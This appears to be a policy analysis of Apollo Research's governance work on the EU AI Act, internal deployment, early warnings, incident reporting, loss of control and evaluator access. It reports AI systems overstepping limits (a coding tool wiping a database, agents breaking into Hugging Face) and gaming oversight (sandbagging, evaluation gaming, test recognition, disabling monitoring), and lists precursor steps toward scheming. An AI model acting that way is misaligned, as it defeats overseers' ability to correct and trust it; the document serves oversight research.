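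A sentence in Recital 97 is much more awkward for Apollo. It says the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and people's rights are not affected. "In any case" suggests that the exception applies even if the model is part of a system in service. The memorandum quotes this sentence only in a footnote, without a rebuttal.

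The Commission's example of placing on the market is the same rule in reverse, so the duties apply if the internal process is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Whether coding is essential depends on how much a company relies on the model. If engineers use it occasionally and could easily manage without it, the exception probably applies. But if the model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, it would be hard to call that coding inessential. The exception should therefore narrow as companies automate more of their work.

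Recital 97 also states that GPAI models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. These are the models that worry Apollo, so it is surprising that Pistillo does not use this sentence. It would not settle the matter, because "relevant" could refer only to obligations that apply once a model is on the market, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Even so, it would strengthen the memorandum by giving Apollo a direct reply to the hardest objection.

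### The research exceptions

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to systems or models "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development. A company could claim that a model working on AI research qualifies. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow because the model must be both developed and used only for science, so a general model that also writes marketing copy would not qualify. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, so a system that a company uses to improve its next commercial model should not qualify either.

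The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include improving a full-scale factory process. He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. He would exempt deliberately faulty "model organisms" and models built to study how neural networks work. He would class making better use of computer chips, or repairing weaknesses in existing products through further training, as product-oriented.

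The comparison helps in judging purpose but not scale, because AI models have no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Pistillo recognises that some scientific projects are enormous, such as the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and that the EU may want advanced AI to support projects of that size. Other EU laws may also support an AI company's case. For example, under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded research.

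Purpose can also be unclear. A researcher with no product in mind might discover a new way for models to learn, and the company might build its next model on it a year later. The wording leaves another gap. Because it exempts "AI systems or AI models", a company could put a general model into a system built only for science and argue that this is enough for the exemption to apply. Pistillo's main examples of exempt research are kinds of work that Apollo does or plans to do. This does not make his reading wrong, but other readers might draw the line elsewhere.

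Article 2(8) is less of a problem for Pistillo's argument. It excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is "placed on the market or put into service". He reads this as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the exclusion ends when employees begin to use the system for real work, which is consistent with the rest of Article 2.

It is hard to decide when that happens. Kwon and Casper point out that a system can move gradually from experiments to everyday use, with no single moment of deployment. Ten engineers might try out a model in March, and a whole department might depend on it by July, while the company still calls it a test. Pistillo leaves open whether the exclusion covers all training and experiments before deployment or only some. The AI Office would need evidence of how people used the system, and most of that evidence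 belongs to the company.

### An invented company with a Dublin office

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield trains a model above the Act's computing threshold and decides never to release it. Its Irish subsidiary employs 60 engineers in Dublin. They use the model through an internal tool to write code for a chatbot that Larkfield sells in Europe, and to run experiments for Larkfield's next model. The chatbot runs on an older model from a different training run.

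Larkfield has supplied the internal tool, which is an AI system, for use in Dublin. This looks like putting it into service, either for Larkfield's own use or by supplying it to the subsidiary as a deployer. Under Recital 97, the unreleased model then counts as being on the market. Larkfield would reply that its use is purely internal. That reply is weak for the chatbot's code if the engineers depend on the model, but stronger for the experiments, because the next model is not yet a product and may never become one. The AI Office could answer that Larkfield is using the same model for both, and that one essential use is enough to bring it under the Act.

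Neither research exception helps Larkfield much, because it did not build the model solely for science, and daily work on a commercial chatbot is hard to describe as testing. The Act probably covers the model because of the coding. If the Dublin staff did only research, its coverage would be much less certain.

Small changes to the facts could alter the answer.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
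| Dublin also uses the model to screen job applicants | The case for coverage is stronger, because this affects people's rights |
| Dublin uses only a small separate model, built to study how deception develops | Article 2(6) exempts that model |
| Larkfield decides to release the model in the EU next year | The duties before release apply, whatever the answer on internal use |
| Larkfield blocks access from Dublin but sends the results there | Only the argument about output remains, and it may not bring in the duties for models |
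| Larkfield closes the Dublin office and keeps the results in California | None of the four routes applies to the internal tool |

The last two changes are the most serious for Apollo. Larkfield could avoid most of Apollo's argument by changing who can log in. The research that Apollo fears would continue in California with the same model and risks, and the EU would have less information about it. A broad reading of the Act might encourage companies to keep their best internal tools away from European staff.

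### How California dealt with it

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, explicitly mentions internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally", and every quarter they must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

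If Larkfield were large enough, it would have to report to California whether or not anyone in Dublin used the model, so no one would need to argue about whether an employee's laptop is part of the Union market. This is an advantage of California's law over the EU Act, and it shows that lawmakers can cover internal use in a few clauses.

SB 53 does not define "extensively", so a company could argue that its internal use has not reached that level. The state receives summaries, not the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check the summaries. New York's RAISE Act has very similar provisions on internal use and the same undefined word, but it also requires large developers to register with the state. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban some deployments, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer,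 so the ban would never apply to a purely internal system.

On the EU, Kwon and Casper reach almost the same conclusion as Pistillo. They think most internal GPAI models in practical use would come under the Act once they are part of a system. They follow the same steps and give the same two examples of exempt research, so they were probably relying on his memorandum. Their agreement shows that other researchers found his argument useful, but does not independently confirm it. Their discussion of the Act's scope does not cover the exception for purely internal processes either.

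They go further than Pistillo by asking what would happen if the Act did apply. Under the Code, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety case no longer holds. An internal model may change every week as the company trains it further and connects it to new tools. The company could treat each change as minor, even if the changes together made the model much more capable.

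Regulators also have difficulty finding internal systems, because these lack the users, journalists and independent researchers who notice problems in public models. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to show that it has authority over a system, but needs that authority to get the information. The EU helps with this by requiring companies to notify the Commission about large models. But a company that believes the Act does not cover its internal model may also believe that it has nothing to notify.

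### What a legal argument can achieve

The European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, and its *General FAQ* repeats this. But neither document covers whether using a model to build its successor, the case that matters most to Apollo, counts as essential for a product. The guidelines, which are not binding, set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's enforcement powers are still new, and a dispute would normally take years to reach a judgment.

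Pistillo wrote the memorandum for the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* and marked it as not yet reviewed. A chapter in an academic commentary would carry more weight with judges and officials than a paper on Apollo's website, because other lawyers would have examined it, but it would still have no legal force. A reviewer should ask Pistillo to address the sentence on purely internal processes.

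Apollo cannot claim credit for the Commission's position. The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, five months before the memorandum. *AI Behind Closed Doors* could have influenced them, since it appeared in time for the consultation that the Commission opened that April. But the guidelines' example of internal processes closely follows recital 97, which lawmakers had settled in 2024, so the Commission hardly needed another source. METR and several other researchers also wrote about internal deployment in 2025.

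The memorandum could have more effect when the Commission reviews its guidelines, which it has promised to do as technology and the market change. The Commission could then add an example about automated AI research without asking Parliament to amend the Act. Apollo has done much of the legal work that officials would need. The memorandum explains how the Act could apply but contains no specific request to the Commission, so it would help if Apollo proposed the wording of an example.

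The AI Office may also settle the question privately. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials prefer to begin with technical discussions with companies, and use formal powers if these are not enough. An official could use Pistillo's argument there to ask about an unreleased model, and the company might answer to avoid a dispute, even if its lawyers thought they would win in court. A small organisation's legal work can probably be most useful in these discussions, although the public might never learn of its effect.

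Apollo's reading of the Act would be less useful against a company determined to resist. Such a company would have strong arguments based on the wording for models and the exception for internal processes, and it could pay for far more legal advice than Apollo can. Even if Apollo's reading were fully accepted, the Act would not cover systems that nobody in the EU uses and whose output never reaches the EU. To have those systems covered by law, Apollo would have to persuade lawmakers in the places where the companies do their research.

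## Definitions and warning systems offered to governments

Even if a law covered every internal model, officials would still have to decide which signs of danger to look for and how to respond to them. Apollo's governance team began working on these questions in 2024 with an early warning scheme. It then designed a procedure for handling incidents and, in November 2025, published a guide to loss of control.

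### Warnings before a red line

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess their models' risks and set thresholds for unacceptable ones. They also promised to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. They did not specify which details they would share, or when. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) found that companies usually disclosed dangerous capabilities at release or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the document describing its safety tests until August.

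Pistillo and Stix proposed breaking each dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, the smaller skills that a model must have first. Similarly, a burglar must be able to hold tools before he can pick locks, and picking locks helps him open a vault. The idea came from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop.

Developers and governments would arrange these skills in zones according to how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The paper's example is scheming. Working back from the red line, the steps are roughly these:

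1. The model can game evaluations without anyone noticing.
2. Before that, it can pursue goals covertly, and lie about them in tests, while under strong oversight.
3. Before that, it can do the same under weaker oversight. It can also sandbag, deliberately hiding its abilities.
4. Before that, it can work out that discovery would make its goals harder to achieve, and that it needs to evade or disempower its overseers.
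5. Before that, it can recognise that others have power over it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that it could pursue its own in secret.
6. Before that, it can understand that oversight measures may apply to it, and that it and other people can affect each other.
7. At the start, it can reason about itself and achieve goals.

If a developer's tests showed that an unreleased model had reached step 4, the developer would immediately tell AISI, or the equivalent body in its own country. The report would identify the skill and its zone. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models moved towards the red line, classifying it if necessary. The institute would also warn its counterparts abroad, provided they could keep the information equally secure. If the full report was too sensitive, it could share a shorter version with enough detail to act on, as intelligence agencies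 do.

Pistillo and Stix thought AISI was well suited to receiving companies' warnings, partly because it was not a regulator and companies could speak to it without fear of penalties. A year earlier, Apollo had wanted AISI's predecessor to become a regulator. Both positions are reasonable, but one body would struggle to do both jobs. The EU's AI Office already has this problem because it can fine the companies that would report to it. Pistillo and Stix suggested separating the staff who receive warnings from the rest of the office, or protecting companies that report voluntarily. In EU cartel cases, for instance, the first company to provide enough evidence for an investigation avoids a fine.

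The warning system would have given little warning of scheming. Sandbagging is close to the red line, and Apollo reported it in a leading model in December 2024, the same month as the paper. AISI would learn almost nothing from a report that a new model has the most basic skills, since any modern chatbot can reason about itself to some degree. Pistillo and Stix offered their list only as an illustration. To use it, officials would need a test for each skill and an agreed pass mark.

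Apollo later found that its tests for precursors were weak predictors of scheming, which raises a more serious doubt. Scheming may still require these skills, but a model can have them without being close to scheming. An early-warning system needs to test for skills that indicate how near the danger is, and Apollo has not yet shown that its list includes them.

### A common standard for companies

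In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) proposed using the same skills in frontier safety policies, the documents in which companies set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Companies usually define danger by broad thresholds. One of OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and competent testers could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

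Pistillo wanted companies to replace these thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities and commit in advance to particular safeguards for each. Companies would also write safety cases at set points in a model's development. If a company could make only a weak case that a model was safe, it would add safeguards and revise its policy.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could draw up a first list, which official standards bodies could then improve. Pistillo's candidates for the second step included JTC 21, the European committee that Apollo has joined. He acknowledged that experts might never agree on a list, that new capabilities might make it obsolete, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He proposed starting with whatever experts already agree on. That is sensible, but they may agree most easily on basic skills, which give the least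 useful warnings.

The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which Pistillo cited, asked companies to define their risk tiers on a scale that was comparable between companies where possible. The final Code instead lets each company define its own tiers.

Apollo Research presented the zoning scheme at AISI's conference on frontier safety frameworks and the paper on company policies at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In its account of this work, Apollo does not name a government or company that has adopted either proposal, and speaking at a conference does not show that the hosts accepted the advice.

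### What counts as an incident

Early warnings are for models that companies have not yet released. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, designed a procedure for models already in public use. Ortega, who also worked at Apollo, based the procedure on American rules, but any country that gave an agency the necessary powers could use it.

Before releasing a model, the company would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, if a company claimed that its model cannot help an amateur attack the power grid, and then discovered an amateur using it to plan such an attack, it would have an incident to report even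 if the attack never happened.

The procedure continues as follows:

1. The company notifies the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It describes what happened, the effects, and what it has done in response.
2. If the danger is continuing, the agency coordinates the companies and public bodies that can contain it.
3. Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate the cause. It can demand documents, test the model extensively and examine some of its internal workings.
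4. The agency can then order that company, and any others with the same weakness, to improve their safeguards.

Ortega imagines a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails tailored to employees of an electricity grid. The developer, which had claimed that nobody could bypass the model's safeguards, blocks the criminal's access and notifies the agency six hours after discovering the plot. The agency warns the grid operator and gives the criminal's details to the police.

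The agency starts investigating twenty days after the report. It finds that the criminal used a new kind of prompt to fool the filter that checks requests to the model. The agency turns the prompt and similar ones into a test, which all developers must run before releasing a model. It also orders developers that overlooked this type of fraud to add it to their national security cases.

Ortega took each part of the procedure from industries in which accidents can kill many people.

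| Part of the proposal | American precedent |
|---|---|
| Report events that caused no harm | In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a containment system had not worked for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown |
| Report quickly | Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity; laboratories have 24 hours after an organism escapes containment; airlines must report accidents immediately |
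| Contain the danger | The aviation regulator closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center |
| Investigate with full access | Air accident investigators can read flight logs and interview staff; inspectors can enter laboratories that handle certain dangerous organisms without warning |
| Change the rules for everyone | The nuclear regulator stationed inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident; the aviation regulator required reinforced cockpit doors after 9/11 |

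The definition of an incident is the best part of the proposal because it requires companies to do much of the thinking in advance. Under the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, staff must judge whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, and an engineer on call at night may know too little about water treatment or power stations to tell. Under the proposal's definition, the engineer compares the event with a written claim, which is easier.

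But a company that claims less will have less to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests the agency could review each case before release to make sure it contains broad claims such as "this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". That would probably work, but it would involve the agency in every major release, a much larger job than answering an emergency phone line.

Ortega also does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. If the threshold is low, companies might have to report every trick that users post online for getting round a safeguard. If it is high, the agency will not hear about the near misses that the procedure is meant to catch. The paper does not settle how the rules would apply to models that anyone can download, or whether a government agency would have the technical staff to investigate.

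The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because in the United States one agency investigates air accidents and another writes the safety rules. Ortega would have a single agency investigate AI incidents and order the changes. Companies might be less open with investigators who can also impose new duties on them. Apollo made the same argument for sending early warnings to AISI.

The procedure does not cover internal deployment, although Ortega notes that companies could write national security cases for that too. If a company had not released a model, the procedure would not cover the model's escape from a test environment, like the escapes that increased pressure for legislation in Britain in 2026. Apollo published its report on the dangers of internal deployment a month after Ortega's paper, so this gap did not reflect a lack of concern.

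The EU had already put incident reporting into the AI Act when Ortega wrote. The Code of Practice sets a two-day limit for reporting incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and Ortega would allow half that. If the British government's eventual reporting rules define an incident as a weakened safety claim, Apollo will have a good argument that it influenced them, because the definition is unusual.

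### Three degrees of severity

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to define "loss of control" precisely enough for officials to use the term. They worried that a vague definition would lead people to raise the alarm over minor failures and miss the signs of serious ones. They read 130 works on the risks of AI and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic cost. They used those estimates to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

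| Degree | Meaning | Approximate cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, but easy to stop | Below $1.4 billion | A coding tool wipes a company's database after being told not to change anything |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that is difficult but possible to contain | Above $1.4 billion, but short of an existential catastrophe | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow down until people disconnect it |
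| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity | About $550 trillion, the top of the authors' scale | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, though they think some could be early signs of it.

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The Playbook adjusts that figure for inflation. European officials would need to choose their own figure, because a loss manageable for the United States could be a national crisis for Estonia.

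The paper aims to measure both severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). But it uses the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on a single diagonal line on its chart. The chart cannot separate a short disaster from a slow one that nobody can stop, although a government would respond to them very differently. The paper says that cost may not be a perfect measure and recommends research on cases in which severity and persistence diverge.

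The decision to exclude deviations also rests on limited evidence. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, so the authors infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small failures. But people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose dramatic ones, and the authors discarded any whose cost was too hard to estimate. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people might lose their influence to AI without any single disaster.

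### How the definitions compare

The Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, used a narrower definition, in which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

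The owner of the wiped database had failed to direct the AI tool reliably, so the incident could meet the Code's definition if read literally. It would not meet the report's definition, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues make a good legal argument that the Code's drafters did not mean to include such cases, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. The Playbook came too late to shape the Code's wording, but the AI Office could still use it to interpret the text.

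Both official definitions are about whether people can control an AI system, while the Playbook's degrees mostly measure damage. Suppose a model copies itself to servers that its developer cannot reach, then does nothing for a year. The developer can no longer shut it down, which fits the Code's definition, but the model has done no damage that the Playbook's scale could measure. The Playbook recognises that loss of control can develop slowly and be hard to spot, but a scale based on damage does not help with this. An official would do better to use the Code's definition to recognise loss of control and the Playbook's degrees to decide how serious it might become.

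Apollo Research says Stix led the loss-of-control chapter in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The chapter may be more influential than the Playbook, because the report draws on experts from many countries and already has governments' attention. However, the report depends on broad agreement, so a chapter's lead author has limited freedom to promote her own terms. The appointment is better evidence of Stix's standing in the field than of official support for the Playbook.

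### Limiting what an AI system can do

The Playbook recommends controls for immediate use that do not depend on knowing a model's capabilities. It finds no agreement on which capabilities lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. It considers the subject too underdeveloped for policymakers to act on, although Stix and Pistillo, who co-wrote it, had urged companies only a year earlier to start using precursory capabilities.

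Stix and colleagues advise officials to look at a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where people use the system and what they use it for. Affordances are the tools and resources it can use, and permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, a system may have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts.

Imagine that a water company wants an AI agent to schedule repairs to its pumps. It could apply the framework like this:

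- **Context:** Water supply is critical infrastructure, so the company treats this as a high-stakes use. It works out what else could fail if the agent made a serious mistake, such as the supply to a hospital.
- **Affordances:** The agent needs sensor readings and the repair calendar. It does not need the internet or a connection to the pump controls, so the company provides neither.
- **Permissions:** The agent can read the sensor data and suggest dates, but an engineer must approve every repair.

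The company would repeat this exercise at set intervals and whenever the risks changed, for instance after a model update. It would also warn its engineers that a more advanced system might try to persuade them to give it more access. The authors also class military operations and AI research as high-stakes. They would rule out some uses completely, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons.

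Officials could apply this advice to their own departments without a new law. Much of it is also ordinary computer security, where giving each user or program only the access it needs is an established principle, so a government that followed the advice might have got it from somewhere else. Apollo describes the Playbook as a way for governments to start preparing now, but does not name a government that uses its degrees or its framework.

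### The "state of vulnerability"

According to the Playbook, these limits are unlikely to last because restricted systems are less useful. Companies and armed forces will want to give more capable systems more access, particularly if their rivals have already done so. The Playbook argues that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause loss of control if something goes wrong.

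Misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could cause loss of control. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction. Stix and colleagues therefore conclude that governments should assume loss of control will eventually happen unless they prevent it. They recommend that governments try to avoid the state of vulnerability or, if they cannot, contain the danger indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans.

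The weak point in this argument is the word "eventually". If the chance of disaster were a constant 1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 63%, but at 0.01% a year it would be only about 1%. Disaster would be almost certain eventually in both cases, but a government would be right to respond very differently to them. The paper deliberately gives no estimate of the probability, so its argument supports preparing for disaster but cannot show how much to spend on preparations or which uses of AI to forbid.

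Another difficulty with the definition is that a failure in a state of vulnerability is supposed to be enough to cause loss of control. If safeguards can reliably contain the failure, society is arguably not in that state. Officials would find it more useful to ask which failures their safeguards could contain, and to test the answer.

### Mapping the dangers of automated AI research

One question the Playbook left for later research was which sequences of events are likely to lead to loss of control. On 17 June 2026, Apollo Research published *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, which traces paths from the automation of AI research to loss of control. The paper continues Apollo's work on internal deployment, because companies carry out this research internally with their own systems.

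The map is part of a larger project. In May, Apollo Research said it would give significant attention to automated AI research for the rest of 2026, particularly "AI handoff", the process in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems. Such a map could help officials ask a company where in its research a person still checks the AI's work, and what would happen if that check failed. Only the AI Office might be able to compel an answer, and only if the AI Act covers the company's model.

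## Money, access and independence

Apollo needs inside access to AI developers to help officials judge what those companies tell them, and the developers decide what it sees. Developers also pay for some of its tests, and its budget is small. Its influence and independence therefore depend partly on companies it wants governments to regulate.

### Nine months of money

In its founding announcement, Apollo Research estimated that it was $1.4 million short of the funding it needed for its first year. It thought it could usefully spend up to $4–6 million more than it already had, and raised that estimate to $7–10 million in early June 2023 after changing its hiring plans.

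Apollo Research's finances were steadier by December 2024, but still short-term. It reported that its reserves had averaged nine months of funding since the spring, and that it aimed never to fall below six. Its income came from foundations, individual donors, governments and AI companies, and it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year. Fundraising still took its leaders away from research and management, and Apollo admitted that its salaries were uncompetitive.

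Apollo had enough money for nine months, but consulting on and drafting the EU's Code of Practice took eleven, and a technical standard can take three years. The rules it was advising on might not be finished before its money ran out, so it had good reason to look for a steadier income.

The public bodies that Apollo advises have far more resources than it does. AISI's 250 employees outnumber Apollo's European staff by about seven to one. AISI's July 2025 research contract with Rethink Priorities UK is worth up to £5 million, which is close to the most Apollo first thought it could usefully spend on top of its starting funds. The AI Office's tender for outside help is worth up to €9.08 million.

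The companies have even more money. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, twenty times the top of Apollo's 2023 estimate. Little of that will go on lobbying, but a company of this size can afford permanent lobbyists and law firms in Brussels. Apollo's About page lists three people in governance: Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and Alejandro Ortega.

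Apollo's three policy staff cannot attend every meeting about the AI Act, so Apollo has sensibly concentrated on a few subjects that most lobbyists know little about. A company can easily outspend Apollo in a general argument about regulation, but it has less of an advantage when an official asks how a model behaves when it detects signs that it is being tested, because few organisations have measured that.

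### Testing by permission

Apollo Research has no legal right to test anyone's model. Companies that sign the EU's Code must admit external evaluators, but they choose which ones. Even so, Apollo wrote in May 2026 that it had been working with all the leading AI companies on pre-release tests.

This lets Apollo tell governments something that no single developer can. If one company's model deceives its testers, Apollo may know whether other companies' models do the same. Officials may only need to contact the developer about a fault in one model, but a problem across the industry gives them a reason to write a general rule.

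Apollo may need a developer's consent to publish what it finds. It compared the early version of Claude Opus 4, which it had advised Anthropic not to deploy, with the released version, and published the results "with the permission of Anthropic". The released version schemed half as often when researchers gave it no goal and no encouragement, but its rate of scheming did not change significantly when they pushed it strongly towards a goal. A regulator would want to know this, because it suggests that Anthropic's further work reduced one kind of scheming and left another much as it was. If Anthropic had refused permission, regulators would probably not have seen the comparison.

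Suppose Apollo tests an unreleased model and finds that it disables its own monitoring. A month later, an official at the AI Office asks Apollo whether rules on internal use are urgent. If Apollo's contract forbids it to discuss the model, it can answer only in general terms, and the official can't tell whether the answer reflects a new finding or just Apollo's long-held opinion. The AI Office could demand the results from the developer, but only if it knew they existed. A standard contract clause allowing evaluators to report serious findings to a regulator in confidence would solve much of this problem.

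Developers also control how long a test lasts. Some outside reviewers get less than a week with a model before its release, while others get more than 20 working days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators negotiate with the companies without uniform rules to rely on.

### The case for looking inside

In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI systems, asked for evaluators to have access to a model's chain of thought and activations, the tools it uses, and versions of it with fewer safety restrictions.

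Safety training may suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it, so a less restricted version of a model could reveal tendencies that the public version doesn't show. A model's activations (its internal states) can help show when it recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research cites an Anthropic study that used a tool to turn a model's internal states into written explanations. The explanations showed signs of test recognition 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it.

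The assessments of training that Apollo proposed in July would need deeper access again. Apollo Research described three kinds.

| What the outsider examines | What it could reveal | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished versions of the model | A tendency to scheme that disappears from view before release | A competitor could copy the model's abilities from a large quantity of its reasoning |
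| The data and tasks used in training | Whether training rewarded scheming, and whether one faulty dataset or a pressure across hundreds of tasks was responsible | The evaluator also learns valuable technical methods |
| The developer's record of its decisions during training | Whether the company kept adjusting the training until the warning signs went away | Smaller, because a redacted record might be enough |

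A developer can prevent bulk copying by keeping the data on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. It is harder to protect a training method that fits in two sentences, because an evaluator who has learned it cannot forget it. The usual safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors routinely see confidential information and that chip factories handle the designs of competing clients. But such an agreement may also restrict what Apollo can tell a government, so deeper access could reduce how much it is able to report.

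Apollo expected these assessments to delay releases less than ordinary testing does, because they can run alongside training. It wrote in a footnote that regulation could make them compulsory, but it did not expect this to happen in time, so it designed a plan that relied on the companies' cooperation. If Apollo is right, it may achieve more in the next few years by persuading a few companies than by advising governments.

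### Evaluators with a company laptop

The companies soon became more willing. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers store and share code. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as an employee. They could check whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal systems and how its staff respond to a warning, neither of which a test of the model can show. Apollo added that it had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

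The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed on 1 October with four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
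2. Thorough tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

Specific claims are easier to check than a general assurance that a model is safe. A single recorded attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, and an evaluator with access to the company's logs could look for one. The fourth claim is much harder to verify, because undetected reasoning leaves no obvious evidence that detection failed.

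Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore them when making decisions. Developers' commitments so far vary on all of these points. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-level access. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document with a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

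Anthropic has given its deepest access to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs permission to publish.

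OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argued that this first phase did not meet the promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House document, which promised less. It is too early to tell whether Apollo can publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes, or whether OpenAI would change its plans because of one.

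Public reports from embedded evaluators would probably help Britain more than the EU, because AISI cannot demand access to a model. If a company has not shown British ministers a model, a report by Apollo or METR might be the best information they get about it.

### Who pays the evaluator

Apollo stands to gain from the rules it recommends, because each law that requires outside testing creates potential customers for companies that do it. More of these laws are coming. On 9 September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce.

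Apollo's advice can be right despite this interest. Most people who understand how to test AI models do it for a living, so a government that refused to hear from anyone with a stake would lose most of the expertise. Apollo has also proposed measures that would make its own work harder, such as having others verify evaluators' results. Officials can check whether Apollo supports rules that would bring it no business, as it did when it called for whistleblowing channels.

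Payment by developers is a more serious conflict, because it could affect the test results themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published in November that year, describes how Apollo tries to limit the problem:

- It generally charges a fair market rate, and it refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test.
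- Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules are sensible, especially the ban on outside investment, since Apollo could hardly be independent of a developer that owned part of it. But Apollo both wrote the rules and applies them. Customers can also still put weaker pressure on Apollo, because they can hire someone else next time if they dislike a report. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities they issued.

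Apollo advised against deploying the early version of Opus 4, which is good evidence that it will tell a client something unwelcome. It later said it would make "more targeted recommendations" so that neither the developer nor the public would misunderstand them. That may only mean that its advice will be more precise, which would be an improvement. But it could also make Apollo slower to say plainly that a company should not release a model, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

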